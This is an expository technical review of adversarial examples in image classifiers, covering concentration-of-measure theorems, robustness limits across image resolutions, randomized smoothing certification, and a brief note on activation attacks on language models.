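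Recent measurements suggest that ordinary training leaves most directions poorly constrained in large networks too. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from images of random noise and adjusted each one until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real images of one class varied in only about 10 by the same measure. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the adjusted images varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Across 18 networks, the adjusted images tended to vary in fewer dimensions when the network was more robust.

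Random noise already varies in every dimension, so the high figures partly reflect the starting points. They show that small adjustments to almost any noise image can make the network confident, but we can't tell from them which weights are responsible. Salvatore and colleagues did not vary the starting scale or the weight decay, so leftover weights and learned features both remain possible causes.

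## Whether the geometry of the data is the cause

Leftover starting weights and fragile learned features are both properties of a network. A rival explanation is that the geometry of the data causes adversarial vulnerability. According to this explanation, images in high dimensions are spread out so that almost all of them lie close to another class under any classifier. If that were true of photographs, no choice of weights could remove adversarial examples.

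### Concentration of measure on a sphere

The explanation relies on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. An example is a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions whose surface is painted below the equator. In three dimensions, 55% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the paint, including the painted half and a thin band above it.

The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so when d is large, nearly every point is very close to the equator.

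| Dimension d | Share of the surface within 0.1 of the painted half |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 784 | 99.7% |
| 3,072 | Over 99.99999% |

For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any given hemisphere. The same is true of any other region that covers half the surface, because an isoperimetric inequality shows that at least as much of the sphere lies within a given distance of that region as of a hemisphere. So if a classifier assigns half the sphere to one class, almost every point is close to that class, whatever the shape of the boundary.

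### Errors on two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to a made-up task with two classes, points on a sphere of radius 1 and points on a sphere of radius 1.3. They proved that a classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere has errors close to most points:

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about z/√d

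Here z is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. An error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33, so the distance is at most about 0.10 when d = 500 and 0.006 when d = 150,528. To double the distance at d = 500, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about two in a million.

They also trained a ReLU network on 50 million points with d = 500. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet PGD found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

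The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A classifier with its boundary at distance 1.15 from the centre makes none, and every data point is 0.15 from that boundary in any dimension d. In this task, the geometry links robustness to the error rate but does not make adversarial examples unavoidable.

Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST digits do not follow the bound. They constructed a region that contained about 1% of the digits and was an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The digits would therefore allow errors five times further away at a similar error rate.

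### Bounds for every classifier

The theorems in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* cover perfect classifiers too. For data on a sphere, the argument is:

1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere.
2. The other classes cover at least half, so almost the whole sphere lies within ε of them.
3. An image of the chosen class is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly and it is more than ε from the other classes. The safe region is therefore tiny.
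4. If the class's images are nowhere more than V times as dense as a uniform spread, the share of them in the safe region is at most V times that region's share of the sphere.

The probability that a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is therefore at least

1 − V × 0.63 × e^(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 lie in a cube with a volume of 1. Let U be the greatest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, so that U = 1 for a uniform spread. For an L2 budget of ε, the probability is at least

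1 − U × e^(−πε²) ÷ (2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent instead of π because a formula in the paper's appendix omits a factor of ½. The paper's introduction has the right constant, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected the theorem. With 2π, the theorem is false for large images. For example, if images are spread uniformly and a classifier divides them by whether their average brightness exceeds ½, the fraction that are safe at ε = 2 is about twice the printed upper bound.

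With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. A perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by 0.0026, less than one step in an 8-bit file. But images with U = 1 have independent, uniformly random pixels, so they look like static.

Under an L-infinity budget, the cube formula stays the same and gives no guarantee for small ε. No theorem about all classifiers could do much better. For example, suppose a classifier only checks whether the first pixel is brighter than ½. If images are uniformly spread, a per-pixel change of 0.03 can move only 6% of them to the classifier's boundary, however large d is.

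### What happens when U grows with d

Suppose a class evenly fills a box in which each pixel value covers 99% of its range. Its images are still almost pure static, but the box has a volume of 0.99^d, so U = 1/0.99^d. The table shows how large the L2 budget must be before the guaranteed probability rises above zero.

| Input dimension d | U | L2 budget needed | RMS change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
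| 784 | 2,600 | 1.35 | 0.048 |
| 3,072 | 3 × 10¹³ | 2.98 | 0.054 |
| 150,528 | 10⁶⁵⁷ | 21.9 | 0.056 |

At ε = 1 and d = 150,528, the formula gives a lower bound of about −10⁶⁵⁵ on a probability, which is uninformative because probabilities can't be negative.

More generally, if U = e^(λd), the guarantee is empty for large images unless the RMS change exceeds about √(λ/π). For the guarantee not to be empty at an RMS change of 0.01, λ must be below about 0.0003. In the box example, each pixel value would then have to cover more than about 99.97% of its range. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated much larger values of λ for real image classes, and the guarantee is empty for the perturbations that fooled their networks.

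Shafahi and colleagues also prove that if a class fills more than about 10⁻¹³⁷ of the cube, at least one of its images must have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 10. This condition is more demanding than the tiny fraction suggests, because for d = 150,528, a box of that volume with equal sides has sides 0.998 times as long as the cube's.

If images lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, their density is infinite and the theorem does not apply directly. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little random noise to every pixel, which makes the density finite, though it can still be enormous. For example, a single image with uniform noise of up to 0.1 in either direction on each pixel has a density of U = 5^d.

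### Enlarged digits and CIFAR-10

When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, the limit on L2 robustness rose in proportion to the image's width. If the budget grows at the same rate, the exponential term in the cube bound shrinks, but U grows just fast enough to cancel the decrease.

Despite the higher limit, ordinarily trained networks were far easier to fool on enlarged digits than on the originals, even with perturbations measured in L2. The first-order account predicts that the L2 perturbation needed would stay about the same, so robustness fell more steeply than √d growth in the gradient's L1 norm would explain. This may be partly because the researchers changed only the fully connected layer to fit each image size, so the convolutional filters covered a smaller part of a larger digit.

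Adversarial training reversed the order, and L2 robustness then grew in proportion to width. The networks also abruptly became vulnerable as the budget passed a threshold, as the cube bound predicts. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the limit set by the data. The growth with width is only weak evidence for this, because a network that always achieved half the possible robustness would show the same growth.

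They then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (d = 3,136) with CIFAR-10 photographs (d = 3,072). Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in the photographs, so the researchers expect U to be lower and the limit on robustness to be tighter. They conclude that how robust a classifier can be depends more on the data distribution than on the dimension.

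The comparison shows that the input dimension d alone cannot predict robustness. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers did not measure U and because photographs of animals and vehicles are also harder to classify than digits.

### Estimating the limit for real datasets

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the limit from the images themselves. They searched for a region that contained a given share of the images, with as few other images as possible close enough for an attacker to move into it. A classifier that was wrong only in that region would have the lowest possible error rate under attack. For L-infinity budgets, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region.

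The table compares these regions with the robust networks of the time. The figures are error rates on clean images and under attack.

| Dataset and budget | Robust network | Region found in the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity, 0.3 | 1.2% → 10.7% | 1.4% → 8.3% |
| MNIST, L2, 1.5 | 1.0% → 20.0% | 1.1% → 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 12.7% → 53.0% | 14.2% → 29.2% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration could therefore account for only about half of the network's errors under attack. With a smaller region, containing 5.9% of the images, the error rate under attack would be 18.1%. These figures may overstate the limit, since a better search could find more isolated regions. However, no training method is guaranteed to find a classifier whose errors fall only in such a region.

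Later progress supports the conclusion that there was room to improve. A 2023 CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has a 29% error rate under attack at the same budget. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that a more accurate method of estimating concentration also strengthened the original finding. However, the concentration estimates use one image size per dataset, so they do not show how the limit changes with d.

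### The argument from human vision

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reject the idea that the geometry of the data explains adversarial vulnerability on photographs. They point out that the theorems behind this idea assume data spread over all the input dimensions, while real images occupy only part of the space. Pixels also become more correlated as resolution increases, which makes the distribution more peaked. They argue that higher resolution should intuitively help classifiers, as it helps people. They therefore look for the cause in the classifiers.

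*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) treats human vision as a classifier with good, though imperfect, robustness to small L2 perturbations. One such example is enough to refute the claim that no robust classifier can exist for natural images.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a bound on robustness that applies to people as well as to machine classifiers. The bound covers any class that contains at most half of all possible images of a given size. For 224-by-224 colour images, an attacker can change the label of more than 99% of the images in such a class by altering at most 633 of each image's 150,528 values.

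A person who labels pictures on a screen and leaves static unlabelled is a classifier of this kind. The bound is still compatible with robust human vision because it weights every possible image equally. It implies that nearly all the images the person would label are borderline cases, which could lose their label if the right few hundred values changed. Ordinary photographs could all belong to the remaining 1%. The attacker can also change each of the 633 values by the full pixel range, which may be plainly visible.

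### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal and colleagues prove that robustness requires tightly packed data. Their result assumes that the images are scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. If a classifier's error rate is at most δ under L2 perturbations of length ε, then at least one class must have a fraction of at least 1 − δ of its images in a region with a volume of at most C × e^(−dε), where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class.

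A robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside the region for its class, but in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. When d = 3,072, shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.99 leaves only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. If most images are robustly classified, they must fit into a similarly tiny interior.

Tight packing alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have all but a share δ of its images in its own region, and at most a share γ within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then a classifier that assigns everything within ε of a class's region to that class, apart from any overlaps, has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attack.

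The concentric spheres meet this condition. Each sphere has zero volume and the two are 0.3 apart, so a robust classifier exists for any ε below 0.15, even though the trained ReLU network had adversarial examples.

Pal and colleagues also construct an example on a single sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole, and its density rises to infinity there, which makes Shafahi and colleagues' sphere bound vacuous. The other class covers the rest of the surface uniformly. A flat cut at the edge of the first class separates the two perfectly. Moving the cut to a distance of 0.2 from the pole would protect the whole first class against steps shorter than 0.1. In high dimensions, this would misclassify almost none of the second class, because nearly all of it is close to the equator.

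These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, which give useful guarantees only when the data are sufficiently spread out. The results also don't show how to train a robust classifier.

### Limits set by data and gradients set by weights

The data explanation and the first-order explanation both link vulnerability to d, but they make different claims.

| | Geometry of the data | First-order account |
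|---|---|---|
| Classifiers covered | Every possible classifier for the data | Networks with typical random weights, and trained networks that keep similar gradients |
| Proposed cause | The way images spread through the input space | The way weights scale with the number of inputs |
| Conclusion | Most images have an adversarial example within a certain distance | The L1 norm of the input gradient grows as √d |
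| Main gap | Real images may be too tightly packed for the theorem to apply | A large gradient may not change the predicted class |
| Effect of better weights | Cannot overcome the limit | Can remove the growth with d |

Ordinary networks become easier to fool when CIFAR-10 images are enlarged by copying pixels. Only the first-order account can explain this, because copying pixels doesn't change the limit set by the data. That limit could change for photographs that gain real detail at higher resolution, so both explanations could contribute there.

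Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that concerns the network rather than the data. They suggest that the region a network confidently assigns to a class extends in so many dimensions that every image lies close to it. They modelled this region as a randomly placed ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space and varied the number of dimensions the ellipsoid had. Two random images in this space have an average squared L2 distance of 512. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072.

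Their measurements on CIFAR-10 networks also showed that the more dimensions a network's region had, the less the researchers had to change random noise to reach it. This does not establish that the number of dimensions causes vulnerability, since adversarial training could reduce both. The model also falls short of explaining imperceptible attacks, because a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the length of a sign perturbation at 8/255.

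## Networks trained on real images at several resolutions

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, but a camera with more pixels records finer detail. To see how vulnerability changes in this more realistic case, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three collections of images at four sizes.

### Images, networks and attack

The three collections pose quite different tasks:

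- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic pictures from ten image generators, and the network has to tell which generator made each one.

The researchers shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The input dimension d therefore ranges from 12,288 to 480,000, a 39-fold increase.

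The researchers took three convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet (MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50) and trained them further on the new images. They also used CLIP, a transformer that OpenAI trained on images and captions. They left its weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output.

Each architecture had an undefended version and three defended ones. One defence was adversarial training. The other two cleaned the image before classification, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network. There was one network for each combination of dataset, image size, architecture and defence.

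The attack was a version of PGD designed to find the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Its L2 budget of 1,000 was greater than the distance between any two images, so it never restricted the attack. The attack took up to 5,000 small steps and stopped as soon as the predicted class changed. The researchers recorded the mean squared error (MSE) of each successful perturbation and reported the smallest MSE that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the test images it had classified correctly.

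### How much space an image class fills

The researchers first checked whether the concentration theorems could say anything about these images. They fitted a box around each class, with its sides along the class's principal components, which are the directions in which the images vary most, second most and so on. They summarised the volume of the box with a number λ:

volume = e^(−λd)

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then e^(−λ) times the full pixel range. The table gives the average λ over the classes of each dataset.

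| Dataset | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels | Average side at 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 0.10 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 0.07 |

The volume would shrink exponentially with d if λ were constant, but λ rises, so the volume shrinks faster than that. This makes sense for photographs, because neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, which leaves more directions in which the images barely vary.

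Because the classes fit in such small boxes, the guarantee for images in a cube is empty unless the RMS change exceeds about √(λ/π). For the smallest value in the table, λ = 0.80, this threshold is 0.50 of the pixel range. An attacker could turn any image plain mid-grey with an RMS change of at most 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover perturbations that a person might overlook.

The exact values of λ are less certain. Measuring the box requires more images than dimensions, and d is 27,648 at 96 pixels. The researchers therefore flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed the originals until each class had at least 30,000 images. With so few images per dimension, the shortest sides are underestimated. If the images were independent Gaussian samples, this error would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels and 0.03 at 32. It could add more because the images are altered copies of a few hundred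 originals.

This could exaggerate the rise in λ, but the guarantee still does not hold, because even the smallest estimate is more than 2,000 times the limit for an RMS change of 0.01.

The researchers did not measure how far apart the classes are, so the small volumes do not settle whether a robust classifier exists.

### Larger images needed smaller perturbations

The table shows the MSE needed to fool a selection of the networks, in millionths.

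| Dataset | Network | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | MobileNet, undefended | 12.5 | 3.01 | 0.945 | 0.449 | 28-fold |
| Food-30 | ResNet-50, undefended | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 8-fold |
| Food-30 | CLIP, undefended | 3.99 | 2.01 | 1.11 | 0.612 | 7-fold |
| Food-30 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
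| ResynthDB | EfficientNet, undefended | 6.36 | 3.52 | 2.27 | 0.758 | 8-fold |
| ResynthDB | ResNet-50, undefended | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 132-fold |
| ResynthDB | MobileNet, adversarially trained | 71.1 | 37.5 | 5.01 | 0.208 | 342-fold |

On Food-30, the MSE needed to fool a network fell with every increase in image size, for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. On ResynthDB it rose slightly at two of the 48 increases in size, but every network was easier to fool at 400 pixels than at 64. On VegSeed, the MSE needed to fool the most robust network fell about 15-fold, from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels (an EfficientNet) to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 pixels (a ResNet-50).

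The RMS perturbation needed to fool the undefended MobileNet on Food-30 fell from 0.9 of an 8-bit intensity step at 64 pixels (an MSE of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵) to 0.17 of a step at 400 pixels (4.49 × 10⁻⁷). Rounding the attacked image to 8 bits could erase much of the smaller perturbation. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the RMS perturbation fell from 4.5 steps (3.16 × 10⁻⁴) to 1.9 (5.68 × 10⁻⁵).

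The effect had the same direction in such different networks, which is strong evidence that larger photographs are usually easier to attack per pixel. The size of any one fall is less certain, because only one network was trained for each combination and the test sets contained only about 450 to 1,740 images.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, also became easier as the images grew. On the most robust Food-30 network at 64 pixels, they needed on average 3.6 times the MSE of an untargeted attack, compared with 2.6 times at 400 pixels.

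### Comparison with the √d prediction

These attacks minimise the L2 length of the perturbation. To first order, that length is the margin divided by the L2 norm of the margin's gradient, so

MSE needed = (margin ÷ L2 norm of its gradient)² ÷ d

In an untrained network, the L2 norm of the gradient stays constant as d grows. If that held after training, and the margins also stayed constant, the MSE would fall 39-fold between images 64 and 400 pixels wide. If the clean score instead grew as fast as the attacker's shift, as it does in Tanay and Griffin's objection, the MSE would not fall.

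All 16 falls in MSE on Food-30 lie between these two predictions, ranging from 5-fold to 28-fold. When the MSE is converted back to an L2 length, the length needed for the undefended MobileNet rose from 0.39 to 0.46, close to the constant length that first-order theory predicts. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it rose from 2.0 to 5.2, so that network's margin relative to its gradient was about 2.6 times as large at 400 pixels.

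Adversarial training accounts for only part of the difference between these two networks. It reduced MobileNet's fall from 28-fold to 14-fold, but ResNet-50 fell only 8-fold without it. The architecture or the pretrained weights must also matter.

Falls of less than 39-fold likely occur because the convolutional networks average their features over all positions in the image. In untrained networks, this averaging can entirely remove the growth with d. Training may weaken the effect by different amounts in different architectures.

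Extra detail could also have increased the margins. Networks trained on larger images were usually more accurate on clean images, and a network that recognises a dish more easily may place the image further from the decision boundary.

On ResynthDB, the falls were well above 39-fold for seven of the 16 networks, all of them MobileNets or ResNet-50s. The L2 length needed to fool the undefended ResNet-50 fell from 0.29 to 0.16. A gradient of constant L2 norm cannot explain this unless the margin shrank. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension has a stronger effect when a classifier relies on weak cues. Image generators may leave faint traces in fine texture, which shrinking a picture would destroy. A network that learns to use these traces at 400 pixels could be easy to fool because the traces are small.

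The researchers did not measure margins or gradient norms, so these explanations remain untested. The 90% threshold also complicates the interpretation because it depends on the images that are hardest to attack, which may respond to image size differently from a typical image.

The adversarial training may also have been weaker per pixel on larger images. The attack used in training took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that size is the L2 length of each step, as is usual for this attack, no training perturbation could be longer than 2. The RMS change could then be at most 0.018 at 64 pixels and 0.003 at 400. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who removed the trend with strong PGD training, used a per-pixel budget.

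### What the CLIP networks show

CLIP is a special case because it resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so the network has 150,528 inputs whatever the size of the original. If the attacker changes the image before this step, varying the original's resolution changes how many values the attacker controls and how much detail the image has, but not the network's input dimension.

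CLIP still became easier to fool as the images grew. Without a defense, its robustness fell 7-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB. Weights that scale with the number of inputs cannot be the cause, because CLIP's weights were the same at every image size. A simpler explanation is that an attacker who changes a 64-pixel image can create only coarse patterns once it is enlarged to 224 pixels, while a 400-pixel image also allows fine ones. Blur from the enlargement probably doesn't explain the result, because it would more naturally make CLIP easier to fool on the small images.

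The convolutional networks' weights came from training on ImageNet, whereas the √d theorem assumes that new weights are drawn for each image size. The experiment therefore tests how a typical developer's networks behave and provides only indirect evidence about initialization.

### Shrinking the image as a defence

A defender with 256-pixel photographs could average each 4-by-4 block and give the result to a network trained at 64 pixels. As with copied pixels, an attack on the large photograph then needs the same MSE to fool the network as an attack on the small image.

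For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the attacker would then need an MSE of about 3.16 × 10⁻⁴. Against the network trained directly on 256-pixel images, the attacker needed only 8.65 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third as much. The first figure is approximate because the researchers shrank their images by interpolation rather than by averaging blocks of pixels.

Much of the extra vulnerability at 256 pixels is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it means losing detail and some accuracy on clean images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that for very small perturbations, the networks for larger images could still classify more images correctly overall, because their clean accuracy was higher.

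### Larger images at test time

All these comparisons are between networks trained at different image sizes. A developer can also run one trained network on larger images than it was trained on. The weights stay fixed, so the result shows how more pixels affect that particular network, but not how training at a higher resolution would change it.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* tested seven other networks in the same way as the large convolutional network described earlier, and all eight were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. The table shows how the robustness of five of them changed from the training size of 224 pixels, in percentage points, with a per-pixel budget of 4/255. Some have a convolutional stem, which uses a few small convolutional layers in place of the usual step of cutting the image into patches.

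| Network | Best size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 256 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 288 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem | 288 | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| ViT-S, a transformer | 256 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 256 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

Part of the benefit comes from better clean accuracy, but ConvNeXt-T became more robust even though its clean accuracy did not improve. For the large convolutional network that the researchers tested most thoroughly, about 74% of the correct predictions remained correct under attack at every image size from 224 to 288 pixels.

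The gains are compatible with the finding that larger images make networks easier to fool. Going from 224 to 288 pixels per side increases the input dimension d by 65%, so √d growth would strengthen the attack by 29%, and better recognition could outweigh that. There is also less reason to expect √d growth when the weights stay fixed. If a convolutional network averages a feature over all positions, the L1 norm of the average's gradient is at most the average of the L1 norms of the gradients at each position, regardless of the number of positions.

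The researchers also tested these networks with L2 attacks, using a budget of 2 at 224 pixels and scaling it with resolution to keep the RMS change constant. Under these attacks, larger images brought almost no gain in robustness, but the networks with convolutional stems stayed about as robust even at much higher resolutions. Relying on the L-infinity result alone would overstate the benefit of larger images.

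Training at a higher resolution can help too, as it did for the PGD-trained networks in the 12-class ImageNet experiment.

### Larger images tolerate more noise

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so these accuracies are only upper limits on robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a way to prove that no successful perturbation exists within a certain distance. The procedure is:

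1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value.
2. Classify each copy with an ordinary network, called the base classifier.
3. Return the class that comes up most often.

Suppose that the most common class has probability p and all the others together have 1 − p. The prediction is then the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

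R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. In practice p comes from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

The formula does not contain d. A radius of 1.16 allows less change per pixel in a large image, which would seem to make the guarantee weaker, but a large image can also tolerate more noise. The paper shows a hummingbird photograph with noise of σ = 0.5, in which the bird is easy to recognise at 224 pixels but not at 56.

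Cohen and colleagues prove this by averaging pixels. If a smoothed classifier for small images uses noise of size σ, it can classify images twice as wide and tall with noise of size 2σ by first averaging each 2-by-2 block of the noisy image. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the classifier still receives noise of size σ. It makes the same predictions, but R doubles because the added noise is twice as large.

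The L2 radius thus grows in proportion to the image's width, while the per-pixel radius stays the same. As with copied pixels, higher resolution improves robustness only as measured in L2.

The paper's results on real data fit this pattern. The table gives the share of test images that the smoothed classifier provably gets right at each L2 radius, with σ = 0.5.

| Dataset | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
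|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| ImageNet | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |

As the radius grows, the share of images with a guarantee falls more slowly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. Per pixel, however, CIFAR-10 does better. A radius of 1.5 on a 224×224 ImageNet image guarantees robustness to changes of about 1/255 per pixel value. The CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 reached about the same per-pixel guarantee on 61% of images, compared with 29% for ImageNet. This comparison is only rough because the two tasks differ in much more than image size.

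### Guarantees against per-pixel changes

A smoothed classifier with an L2 radius of R is robust to per-pixel changes of up to R/√d, where d is the input dimension, by the usual conversion between norms. For R = 1.16, this is 5.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.8/255 on a 224-pixel colour image.

Other kinds of noise do not avoid this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for independent noise of a fixed size on each input, the largest per-pixel radius that the method can guarantee shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. The proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the input values:

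1. The noise in the d values partly cancels, so it changes the sum by about σ√d.
2. An attacker who raises every value by ε changes the sum by εd.
3. The attacker's change overtakes the noise once ε is of the order of σ/√d.

The same contrast between random noise and a sign perturbation makes linear classifiers vulnerable. For p = 0.99, the proof limits the per-pixel radius to at most 7.1σ/√d, about three times the radius Gaussian noise achieves. Uniform noise between −b and b does even worse, with a radius below 2b/d.

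*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to noise that may be dependent across pixels. The noise variance must grow in proportion to d on at least 99% of the pixels to guarantee a fixed per-pixel radius for every possible base classifier. With Gaussian noise and p = 0.99, a radius of 8/255 requires σ = 0.75 for a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 5.2 for a 224-pixel image, where 1 is the full pixel range.

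Blum and colleagues conclude that on large enough images the noise will drown out the useful information. This is true of individual pixels but not necessarily of the whole picture, as Cohen and colleagues' averaging argument shows. The noise's standard deviation has to grow as √d, and if the classifier first averages blocks of pixels, it can grow that fast without making the image's coarse content any less visible. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension of the images to get around their result.

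Their experiment supports this more hopeful reading. They resized CIFAR-10 images to 32, 48 and 64 pixels, trained a separate network at each size, and raised σ in proportion to the width, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The share of images with a given per-pixel guarantee was similar at all three sizes. The networks for the largest images therefore handled twice as much noise without much loss of accuracy. Enlarging the images added no detail, so the experiment does not show whether more detail would improve the guarantees.

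These limits apply to the robustness the method can guarantee using only how often the base classifier returns each class. A particular smoothed classifier may be more robust than its guarantee, so none of these limits proves that it is easy to fool.

### Input size in language models

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute internal values called activations for each one. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the activations of some tokens to make a model produce a chosen continuation. The maximum length of continuation an attacker could force grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations they controlled, and controlling one token was enough to determine as many as about 100 output tokens. Across models that differed in size by a factor of 100, it took roughly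 16 to 25 bits of control over the input to determine one bit of output. These results measure how much output an attacker can specify, whereas the √d result concerns how far a score moves when every input value changes by a small fixed amount, so the linear growth does not imply that gradient norms grow at any particular rate. Fort also varied how much of the model's internal state the attacker controlled, rather than training models with larger inputs.
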